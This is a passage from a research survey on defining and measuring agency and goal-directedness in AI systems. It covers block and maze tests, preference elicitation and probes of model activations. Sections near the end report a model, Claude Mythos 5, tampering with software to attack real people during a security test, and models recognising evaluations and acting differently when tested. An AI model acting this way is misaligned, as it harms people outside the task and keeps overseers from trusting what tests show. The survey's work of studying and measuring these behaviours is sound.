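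The line between a variable and a condition is also up to the modeller. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller can often choose whether a change counts as ordinary interaction or as the system altering the terms of that interaction. The same choice determines whether a device belongs in Class II or Class III, and whether Kenton and colleagues' method treats something as an event or as a mechanism. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, an ideal definition would let someone identify the agent, its boundary and its norms almost automatically from a set of equations alone, without being told what the variables stand for. They say their own definition can't yet do this.

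### Software that does not maintain itself

Most software depends on people to keep it running and to decide what counts as success. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system whose only norms come from outside, such as one that optimises a function somebody else has fixed, should not serve as a model of agency. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) applies their conditions to language models and finds that the models don't meet them, because a language model's activity doesn't produce or maintain it and its norms come from outside.

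The paper takes GPT-3 as its main example. The model's parameters stay fixed while it runs, and it has no internal memory from one word to the next, but each word it produces becomes part of its next input. AI agents that store lessons from past attempts have more memory, but the objection about norms still applies to them, because remembering how to complete a task doesn't make an agent's existence depend on completing it.

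López-Díaz and Gershenson reach a similar conclusion about current AI. A system may be very skilled at tasks people have defined, but it doesn't produce the parts that give its signals meaning, and it has nothing at stake in success or failure. They don't rule out an artificial agent in their sense, but it would have to help produce and repair the structures that guide its behaviour, and be able to revise what it senses and controls. They regard xenobots, small robots built from living cells, as useful test cases because people design part of their organisation and the cells produce the rest.

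Under Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, the answer could depend on the timescale. Over a day, a program stored on a disk resembles the rock, since it survives regardless of what information it holds about its users. Over several years, developers may keep the programs that serve users well and delete the others. That information could then help a program persist, and scrambling it would lower the program's viability. The program would still do nothing to repair itself, so it would fail Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions on either timescale.

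A system may also pursue a goal competently even if it is not an agent by these accounts. A chess program has no stake in winning, but it may beat every human opponent.

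## Measuring goal-directedness in language models by their behaviour

A language model that builds a poor tower of blocks may lack the ability to build a better one, or may have that ability and not fully use it. Most behavioural measures can't distinguish these cases. For a known goal, MEG can give the same score to a weak system that uses all its ability and a skilled one that uses little. Arghal and colleagues warn that consistent failure may reflect limited ability, and they ran ordinary ability tests on their model before judging how it pursued goals in a gridworld.

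*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* builds the distinction into the measure. It asks how much of its relevant ability a model puts to use when somebody gives it a goal:

GD(π, c, R) = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max over π′ in Π_c of E[R_π′] − E[R_π₀]).

R is the total reward on the task, π is the model's policy, and π₀ is a policy that acts at random. Π_c is the set of policies with the same relevant abilities, c, as the model. The numerator is the model's improvement over chance, and the denominator is the improvement it would achieve if it used its abilities fully. A score of 1 means the model uses its abilities fully, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A negative score means it does worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers underestimated its abilities.

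### Simulating a model that does its best

The denominator is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a model would do at its best. The researchers estimate it by splitting each task into subtasks, testing the model on each one separately, and simulating how well it would do on the whole task if it performed every subtask as well as it did in those tests.

All the tasks involve three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model reasons in text and then chooses an action, such as measuring a block or stacking it on another. Measurements are typically off by 10% of the block's height, but the model may repeat them any number of times. For a 9 cm block, one reading is typically off by 0.9 cm and the average of nine readings by 0.3 cm.

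| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, making the lower one as tall as possible | Listing arrangements, evaluating them, picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same, and also build the towers | The same three, and building a specified arrangement |
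| Combined | Do the same, but measure the blocks first | All of the above |

In Plan and Execute, each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each response from the environment has a 20% chance of including a distracting Wikipedia passage.

For Information Gathering, the simulation starts with the true heights of the blocks. It adds an error to each, drawn from the errors the model made when its only task was to estimate a height. It then picks the two blocks that now look tallest and records their true combined height. The average over 10,000 repetitions is the height the model should reach at its best. The baseline comes from picking two blocks at random.

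The score covers a small range of heights. With five blocks, a random pair is 15 cm tall on average and the best pair is 17.5 cm, so perfect measurement adds 2.5 cm. With three blocks, it adds 1.25 cm. A model that measures perfectly but builds towers 0.25 cm too short on average would score 0.9 with five blocks and 0.8 with three.

### A weak model that scores higher

Because the measure compares each model with its own abilities, a weak model can score higher than a strong one. The following figures for the five-block task are invented:

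| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two random blocks (cm) | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Full use of the model's abilities (cm) | 16.0 | 17.4 |
| Tower the model actually builds (cm) | 15.9 | 16.2 |
| Goal-directedness | 0.9/1.0 = 0.90 | 1.2/2.4 = 0.50 |

The strong model builds the taller tower, so MEG would rank it first. But it achieves only half of the improvement its abilities allow, while the weak model achieves nearly all of the improvement possible with its own abilities.

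Real models showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built specified arrangements almost perfectly when that was their only task, but did no better than the other models on Plan and Execute, so they received lower goal-directedness scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes on Plan and Execute, but scored very highly because they did the building step about as well there as on its own.

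### What the models did

The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025: three versions of Gemini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model attempted each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed. Even they seemed to fall somewhat short of a full score on Information Gathering and the Combined task, though the margin was too small to be certain. Several models reached a full score on Cognitive Effort.

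The shortfall came largely from careless measurement. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be, though the instructions did not give the range. In a run of Information Gathering, the same model measured the two tallest-looking blocks four times each and the other two once each, and built the best possible tower. A model can therefore make full use of an ability without measuring every block as often as possible.

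The models' goal-directedness scores put them in roughly the same order on all four tasks, though this order did not match their order in performance. The researchers also compared the scores with two simpler measures of persistence. In one, a tower of 15 blocks collapses partway through construction, and the model can rebuild it or give up. The other was the number of times a model measured a block before settling on its height, much as psychologists observe how long people continue a task with diminishing returns. Both gave a similar order, except for the Gemini models in the first and Gemini 1.5 Flash in the second. This is reasonable evidence of a stable trait, but all six measures used blocks, and the researchers would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields.

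They also tried to change Gemini 2.0 Flash's goal-directedness on Information Gathering by adding a sentence to the prompt. Telling the model to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model did far worse than it would have if it had fully used its abilities.

### When the ability test goes wrong

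A model might get worse at measuring during a long task simply because the conversation is long. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so length was not the full explanation, although it did hurt Gemini 1.5 Flash on some tasks.

A model might also fail because it doesn't see how the subtasks fit together, which would be a failure of planning. In the transcripts, the models nearly always had the right approach, but on the three tasks with two towers they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

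The most serious assumption is that models use their abilities more fully on short subtasks than on long tasks. If the invented strong model had been just as careless when measuring was its only task, the simulation might have put its best tower at 16.2 cm instead of 17.4 cm. Its score would then have been 1.2/1.2 = 1, and a model that held back on every task would have appeared fully goal-directed. Models did measure more carefully in the separate test, which supports the assumption but doesn't show that they did their best there.

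Models have also become much better at planning since these tests. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning problems, while the best conventional planning program solved 234 and GPT-3.5 solved none. These results don't directly measure how fully newer models use their abilities, and the block tasks may now be too easy to measure it. Five blocks can form two towers in only 15 ways. If a model can list and evaluate all of them without error, the best result it can achieve is the best possible result, and the measure becomes ordinary performance on a different scale. To distinguish such a model's ability from how fully it uses that ability, researchers would need tasks that it cannot do perfectly.

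### The goal in the prompt and other goals

The prompt states the goal in all these tasks. The score measures how fully a model pursues that goal, and can't be used to find goals the researchers didn't think of. They point out that developers may also have trained a model to give short answers and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring blocks many times.

Suppose the hypothetical strong model reaches 16.2 cm with five readings and would reach 17.4 cm with thirty. The 25 extra readings add 1.2 cm, or about 0.05 cm each. If the model's training penalises each reading as much as losing 0.1 cm of height, stopping at five is better than continuing to thirty. The behaviour that scores 0.50 for building a tall tower may therefore be a very good way to build a fairly tall tower quickly.

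One way to look for goals that nobody put in the prompt is to ask a model to choose between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answers "A" appears indifferent.

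They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because a model may answer differently when asked again, the utility of outcome x is a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

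This utility function can fail to fit a model's choices, unlike one that rewards exactly what a system does. There are 124,750 pairs of outcomes but only 1,000 fitted numbers, and no set of means can represent a cycle in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If a model chose at random between the outcomes in each pair, about a quarter of all triples would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices, so by the standard of compression they capture a real pattern.

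Some of the preferences had the structure expected of an agent. Mazeika and colleagues described situations that lead to a good or a bad result with different probabilities, such as a 70% chance of the good result in one situation and 20% in another. If the good result is worth 1 and the bad one 0, the situations should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models came closer to this consistency, but not when the stated probabilities were unrealistic. In open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

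The method can also find preferences that a model may deny when asked outright. For example, Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. The tenfold figure depends on the assumption that utility grows with the natural logarithm of the number of lives. If the same increase in that logarithm adds the same utility in both countries, a tenfold exchange rate corresponds to a fixed gap of 2.3 in the logarithm.

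These are mostly stated preferences, however, and a goal must also organise behaviour. A model could rank 500 outcomes consistently without acting to bring any of them about. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found a clear gap between answers and actions. During a security test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software. In simulated repeats, it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

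### What a chatbot wants

Philosophers disagree about whether such answers express desires. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend the idea that even new text from a model may inherit its meaning from text that people wrote, but raise a problem for it from cases where a model seems to refer to something new. If the idea is right, a model's stated preference might be closer to a summary of human preferences than to a wish of its own. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine whether a model has beliefs and desires by asking whether it has internal representations and dispositions to act.

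Interpretationists such as Dennett hold that a system wants whatever it is most useful to treat it as wanting. An interpretationist would look for the desire that best predicts a chatbot's behaviour across many conversations. "Build a tall tower" predicts its behaviour in one of them. "Do what the user asks" covers far more, and "do what the user asks, but don't take too long" also predicts the missing measurements. This approach can find a goal that isn't in the prompt, but the interpretationist has to decide when a better prediction justifies a more complicated desire. The block tests don't require that decision because their goal is fixed in advance.

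### Models that suspect a test

All these methods observe a model during a test, and the model may recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

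A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a figure from Anthropic that comes closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a real choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

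Suppose, hypothetically, that a model has a goal-directedness of 1 when it suspects a test and 0.5 when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs but only 10% of ordinary use, it will average 0.98 in the tests and 0.55 in use. Tests could also understate a model's goal-directedness in use. A model might also hold back in the separate ability tests, which would lower the denominator of its score and so raise the score, even if it handled the main task no differently.

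More test runs of the same kind would not correct the error, just as more runs with the cheese always on the right would not show whether a mouse is seeking the cheese or just going right. The goals "do the task well" and "do the task well when somebody is testing" predict the same behaviour whenever the model thinks it is being tested. An experimenter can distinguish them only in runs where the model doesn't suspect a test, and there are few of those if it suspects one in 96% of runs. Those few runs may also differ in other ways, such as being easier.

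This ambiguity has already affected how people interpret results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers repeated the security test, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of the test.

Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss than good behaviour. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but Järviniemi and colleagues found its justifications invalid. They recommend treating harmful actions in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because a model that wrongly concludes its targets are simulated can harm real people.

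## Looking for goals inside a language model

Two models can give the same answers in every test and still work differently inside. Researchers hope that such differences could reveal a goal that a model conceals or has had no occasion to act on. Their main tool is the probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from a model's activations. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model uses to represent every token (a word, part of a word or symbol) in the text it processes. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe for truth. Researchers ran a model on statements they knew to be true or false, recorded the activations and trained a probe to tell the two kinds apart. The probe worked on the early to middle layers, so a model that gives a wrong answer may still have represented the right one.

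A successful probe shows only that the information is present. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues warn in *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) that a powerful probe may learn to work out the answer itself, and that the model may not use the information a probe finds. A probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong layer or token. Probing for goals has the further problem that training a probe requires labelled examples, so somebody must already know which systems have which goals.

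### Sparse and dense training

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* was an early attempt to get around this problem by using the way a system was trained as the label. Its basic measure compared policies that are optimal for random rewards with random policies. Another version compares sparse rewards, which cover only a few transitions, with dense ones, which cover them all:

G(π) = P(π | optimal for a random sparse reward) / P(π | optimal for a random dense reward).

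A system often has to plan many steps ahead to do well on a sparse reward, so a high ratio is meant to indicate that the system is planning far ahead to reach a simple goal.

To apply this idea to language models, the researchers fine-tuned copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on worked solutions to school maths problems. Training corrected the model's prediction of every token in a solution in the dense version, and of only one token, chosen at random, in the sparse version. A classifier learned to tell dense copies from sparse ones by their activations. It was right more than 70% of the time on copies fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems. It also placed copies trained on ten tokens per solution between the dense and sparse copies, although its training data included no such copies.

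The classifier detects a real difference, but probably not one in goal-directedness. All the copies learned to reproduce worked solutions and differed only in how much feedback they received. Feedback from a single token is much noisier than feedback from a whole solution, and this difference could leave traces in the activations whether or not the model has a goal. The researchers acknowledge that they had no ground truth to check against and that their classifiers may have picked up features of the fine-tuning process.

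One of their own checks in the taxi-driving game also failed. They altered 70 to 80 actions in each trained policy, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers' ratings of goal-directedness should have fallen, but they stayed about the same.

### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues studied a goal they could state exactly. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid, with separate symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and the model's position. At each step the model reasoned in text and then moved up, down, left or right. The 300 grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open rooms to mazes without loops. The model could always see the whole grid. In earlier trials with hidden squares, models including GPT-5.1 Thinking retraced their steps needlessly and walked towards known dead ends, which made it hard to distinguish a lack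 of ability from a lack of goal-directedness.

The model made the best possible move 97.3% of the time in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest. It made no mistakes in open rooms but chose wrong moves a third of the time in the densest mazes.

To rule out a simple bias, such as always turning right, the researchers rotated, reflected, and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to performance.

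Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Fewer than 3% of its moves were non-optimal, and 75% of those took it towards the key, so non-optimal moves towards the key made up only about 2% of all moves. Some of these would have happened by chance, since up to two of the four directions bring the model closer to the key.

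In a third kind of grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Measuring the key's influence would also require knowing how often the model takes that path when there is no key on it.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from its training data that keys bring progress in games. The prompt could also be responsible, because it explains at length how keys work and stresses that the model must pick one up before opening a door. Either way, the description "reach the goal" leaves out something that affects the model's behaviour.

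### Reading a map from the activations

A model may make a wrong move because it isn't pursuing the goal, or because it is pursuing the goal but represents the positions of things incorrectly, like the delivery drone with the mislabelled map. To distinguish these cases, Arghal and colleagues tried to recover the model's internal representation of the grid.

The researchers recorded activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, just before the model starts to reason. The probe received these activations together with the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether that square was a wall, open space, the goal or the model's position. Repeating this for every square produced a complete map. The probe learns from data which beliefs to assign to the model's internal states, whereas in Virgo and colleagues' interpretation maps the observer chooses the assignment.

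A non-linear probe, which can combine its inputs in complicated ways, labelled up to 75.7% of squares correctly. A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of its inputs, labelled 39.1% correctly on grids of the same size. The researchers concluded that the model stores the map in a non-linear form.

This comparison does not support the conclusion, for a reason that Dimofte and colleagues, whose authors overlap with theirs, give when discussing a similar probe. A linear probe computes a score for each possible label, such as "goal":

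score = w · h + ax + by + c,

where h stands for the activations and x and y are the coordinates. The difference between the scores of two squares depends only on their coordinates, because w · h is the same for both. The activations can therefore raise or lower the "goal" score everywhere at once, but they cannot move the goal from one square to another. Even if the model stored the goal's coordinates as two plain numbers, this probe could not use them to find it.

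Dimofte and colleagues got a different result when they asked a narrower question, whether the goal lay to the left or right of the model. They recorded activations at points in the reasoning where the model seemed to be processing directions. A linear probe was right up to 90.7% of the time and a non-linear one up to 93.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the goal's side often determines the next move, so the probes may partly be detecting the model's plan rather than the goal's location.

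The 75.7% accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. In an empty grid 11 squares wide with a wall around the edge, someone who guesses "wall" at the edge and "open" everywhere else gets 119 of 121 squares right without looking at the model. Accuracy over all squares is therefore weak evidence of what the model represents.

The goal's position is much better evidence. The probe's best guess was on average less than two squares from the true goal, even in grids 15 squares wide. If goals were spread evenly over such a grid, always guessing the centre would miss by about 6.5 squares. The activations contain the goal's approximate location, although the probe often labels several neighbouring squares as the goal and recovers the walls less well.

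After the model has reasoned, the map is harder to recover from its activations, with accuracy falling from about 75% to 60%, but the next move is easier to recover. A separate decoder, which had to predict up to ten moves at once, got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before reasoning and 66.5% using those from after. The earlier activations worked better for longer sequences, but even with them the decoder got the first five moves all right only 7.3% of the time. Guessing each move at random would succeed 0.1% of the time, though this is a weak baseline because paths often continue in a straight line.

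A map that marks the goal square is not itself a goal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) characterises goals as representations that control behaviour through a principle of rationality and combine systematically with other representations. A representation of the square's location does not control behaviour by itself, and a model told to avoid the square would need it too. Comparing the activations under instructions to reach the square and to avoid it would show whether a probe can also detect which of these the model is trying to do.

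### Do the actions fit the map?

Arghal and colleagues next worked out the best moves on each decoded map, using the most probable positions of the model and the goal. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on its decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one. The researchers infer that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

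But the model's moves fit the true grid even better, at 86.9%. If the decoded map were an accurate record of what the model believes, and the model acted on those beliefs, one would expect the opposite. The researchers also report the reverse calculation, which is how many moves that are wrong on the decoded map are right on the true grid. Putting the two together gives approximately these numbers for every 1,000 moves:

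| Moves that are optimal | 7-square grids | 15-square grids |
|---|---:|---:|
| On the true grid | 973 | 787 |
| On the decoded map | 901 | 785 |
| Only on the true grid | 86 | 131 |
| Only on the decoded map | 13 | 128 |

In small grids, the true grid explains 86 moves that the decoded map does not, and the decoded map explains 13 that the true grid does not. In large grids, the two explain the moves about equally well.

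The researchers attribute this to choosing a single square for the goal, which discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate positions for both the goal and the model, the decoded maps fitted the moves better than the true grid did. But allowing more candidates also makes a fit easier, because with ten possible goals in different directions, almost any move might be optimal for one of them. A fair comparison would give the true grid the same number of randomly displaced goals.

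The 57.9% has no baseline either, but one can estimate how many wrong moves a meaningless map would explain. In an open room with the goal diagonally away, two of the four moves are optimal, so a map that put the goal in a random direction would make any given move optimal about half the time. In a maze without loops, only one move is optimal, so the rate would be a quarter, or a half if the model were in a corridor and only ever walked forwards or backwards. The reported rate is 88.4% in nearly open grids, well above chance, but these grids produced few wrong moves. In the densest mazes it is 37.4%, which may be no better than chance.

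These estimates could be too high, because the decoded map usually resembles the true grid, and a wrong move is never optimal on a correct map. A better test would replace each wrong move with another wrong move from the same square and count how often the replacement is optimal on the decoded map. If the model's own mistakes were optimal on that map much more often than the replacements, the map would explain those mistakes in particular.

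### Changing the activations

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Arghal and colleagues took pairs of small grids that differed in the position of the goal or of the model, so that each grid had a different best move. They copied activations from the model's run on the first grid into its run on the second, a technique called activation patching. If the copied activations encoded the position that the model relies on, the model should have made the move that suited the first grid.

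Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, including patches at the tokens where the probes had found the map. Patching all layers at once did change it, but only at the tokens of the grid itself or just before the model gave its answer. The effect just before the answer is not surprising, since by then the model has already computed the move and the patch may just copy it.

The model may still use the map even though patching a single layer had no effect. The model has to get the goal's position from the grid in the prompt, and patching one layer at the grid's tokens had no effect either. Other layers presumably still carried the original information. But the experiment does not support the claim that the map decoded before reasoning guides the model's moves. The model can attend to the grid in the prompt while it reasons, so it may not need that map at all.

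Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tested the same model in a single grid with a key and a door. A probe identified the model's exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. Random guessing among the 39 squares the model could stand on would be right 2.6% of the time. The researchers also used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much the model valued each state, and calculated how far its moves fell short of the best move given its decoded beliefs. This shortfall shrank after reasoning, even though the beliefs had become vaguer.

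The smaller shortfall might mean that reasoning makes the model act more consistently on what it believes, but part of it may reflect a better fit between the inferred values and the moves. The researchers inferred the values from the model's own moves, separately before and after reasoning, and the values inferred after reasoning predicted moves much better (45.2% against 29.2%).

Their interventions are more informative. In one, they added a sentence to the model's reasoning stating that its second choice was correct. If the model had given its original choice a probability below 70%, it always switched to the second. Even when that probability was at least 95%, it switched 62.5% of the time. When they replaced the reasoning for one decision with reasoning from another, the model usually favoured the move that suited the substituted reasoning over the one that suited the actual grid.

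In this model, editing the activations that the probes read most easily had much less effect than editing the written reasoning. The researchers intervened at the last few tokens of the reasoning, where a probe could predict how settled the model's choice was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing the entire internal state at 12 tokens produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases.

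### A representation of preferences

Work on preferences has come closer to finding something that steers behaviour. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) let Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to carry out. From many such choices they fitted a utility for each task, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for states of the world. They then trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the activations at the end of each task's text. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

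The probe might only have been recognising topics that the model likes. The researchers checked this in several ways:

- A probe trained on the output of a separate text encoder, which represents what a task says but not what the model thinks of it, predicted the utilities less well.
- When the prompt told the model that it adored or hated something, such as cheese, the probe's scores for tasks on that subject changed almost exactly in line with the model's choices.
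- By default, the probe scored harmless tasks above harmful ones in Gemma. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, the order reversed. The text encoder's scores did not reverse.

The probe's weights also define a direction in the space of activations. Gilg and colleagues added this direction to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. In Gemma, this moved the probability of choosing the first task between about 1% and about 99%, depending on which task the direction was added to, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. The maze experiments lack this kind of causal evidence. The researchers found no similar effect in Qwen, although the probe's predictions were more accurate there.

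It is less clear whether such a probe could find a goal that the model's behaviour hides, because it was trained on preferences the model had already shown in its choices. The probe does carry over to some new cases. When trained on Gemma's default persona, it predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.24, even though the two personas' preferences tend to point in opposite directions. But when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen, rather than prompting it, to have a sadistic character, a probe trained on either version was essentially useless on the other. A model that had acquired a hidden goal in training might be more like the fine-tuned Qwen than the prompted Gemma.

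Gilg and colleagues also looked for a set of preferences that stays the same under every persona and found no clear sign of one. A probe may therefore show the preferences of the character the model is currently playing. To find out what the model will do as a different character, a researcher would have to probe it again.

### Can probes find goals at all?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard give reasons to expect probes for goals to fail. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then used linear and non-linear probes to try to identify each network's task from its raw weights, but the probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the probes might have been unsuitable, but they suspect the probes failed because many different sets of weights can implement the same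 goal (which philosophers call *multiple realisability*), so there is no common pattern to find.

A network with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. If it multiplies its input first by a and then by b, it computes abx. The weights (2, 3), (1, 6) and (−2, −3) all compute 6x, while (−2, 3) computes −6x. No weighted sum of a and b reliably separates positive products from negative ones, so a linear probe on the weights fails. The weights still contain the information, and anyone can recover it by multiplying them together or by running the network on the number 1. The problem is worse in larger networks, because rearranging ten hidden units gives more than 3.6 million sets of weights for the same function.

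This does not carry over directly to the activations of a single model. Arghal and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the same network, whose units stay in the same positions from one grid to the next, so the probe only has to learn one of the possibly many ways to store the goal's position. The classifier for sparse and dense training worked across several networks, but these were all fine-tuned copies of one original and probably still encoded information in similar ways.

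Multiple realisability, the possibility of implementing the same goal in different ways, is a bigger obstacle to a general detector of goals, one that could be trained on one family of models and used on another. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that even a single model might implement the same goal in more than one way, so a probe trained on one of these ways could miss the others. This may have happened with the sadistic version of Qwen, where fine-tuning made an existing probe useless.

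Their other argument is that a goal may depend partly on things outside the system. They imagine a mouse that has learned to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. A probe could find a representation of yellow in the mouse's brain without revealing that the mouse is looking for cheese. Similarly, an astronaut on the way to the Evening Star is on the way to Venus, whether or not she knows that they are the same.

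They also cite a study in which mice represented their progress through a task and did not need an explicit representation of the goal to reach it. An investigator who looked only for a representation of the goal would not find one, and might wrongly conclude that the mice had no goal.

For predicting behaviour, however, finding "yellow" may be more useful than finding "cheese", because "yellow" also predicts what the mouse will do when there is a lemon in the maze. But the investigator must first have thought of colour as a possible goal and trained a probe for it.

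## What every measure leaves to the observer

An investigator can train a probe only for a goal that somebody has already thought of. The other measures also depend on choices that somebody makes beforehand. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system's agency can only be measured relative to such choices, and calls the full set of them a *reference frame*.

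"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" splits Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency into four: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. The paper argues that, for each condition, an observer has to make a choice that the system doesn't determine.

The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may be part of the person or part of the surroundings, so the observer has to choose where to draw the system's boundary. The observer also has to choose causal variables to judge whether a system is the source of its actions. A bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats, while a wall hit by a wrecking ball does not seem to be the source of its fall. But Kenton and colleagues accept that their method finds agents only relative to the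 variables in the causal graph.

The condition about goals faces the triviality problem. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20°. A rock could have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. Ruling out these goals requires a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness.

Adaptivity is ambiguous even for a working thermostat. It adapts in the sense that its output changes when the room gets colder, but not in the sense that its rule changes, since it always gives the same output for the same reading. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh argued similarly in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

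Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They leave a mathematical definition of a reference frame, and a proof that agency depends on one, to later work. The argument also has a gap, because a system is an agent only if it meets all four conditions at once. Showing that each condition varies with the frame therefore doesn't show that agency does. Perhaps some frames make a rock the source of its rolling and others make it adaptive, but no sensible frame does both. The rock would then not be an agent in any sensible frame. The gap is easy to close for the thermostat, which goes from agent to non-agent if an observer changes only what counts as adapting and keeps the boundary, the variables and the goal the same.

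### Moving the boundary

The most exact result that Abel and colleagues draw on concerns the boundary between agent and environment. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers programs that learn to play video games, which commonly shrink the screen image before processing it. An analyst can treat the shrinking as part of the player or as part of the game, and the program plays the same way in both cases. But the best possible play may differ, because a player that receives the full image could use details that the shrunken image lacks.

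Jiang shows that the optimal policy and the value of each state depend on where the analyst draws the boundary. The average return of a given policy does not, since anyone can estimate it by running the policy and adding up the rewards. (Abel and colleagues cite Jiang's Proposition 10 for the dependence on the boundary, but in the 2019 version that proposition is about whether data can confirm a certain assumption.)

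This matters for goal-directedness because most measures compare a system with the other policies it could have had. In an example loosely adapted from Jiang's appendix, a mouse faces two doors. The cheese is behind the left door in 90% of trials and behind the right door in the rest. The smell shows which door hides the cheese, but the nerve from the mouse's nose is damaged, so the mouse always goes left.

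| | Nose and nerve belong to the mouse | Nose and nerve belong to the surroundings |
|---|---:|---:|
| What reaches the mouse | The smell | Nothing |
| How often it gets the cheese | 90% | 90% |
| Best possible result | 100% | 90% |
| MEG for getting cheese (nats) | 0.37 | 0.69 |

The mouse makes the same movements under both boundaries, but its score is almost twice as high under the second, where it does as well as any mouse could. Under the first, it ignores useful information and falls short of the best policy.

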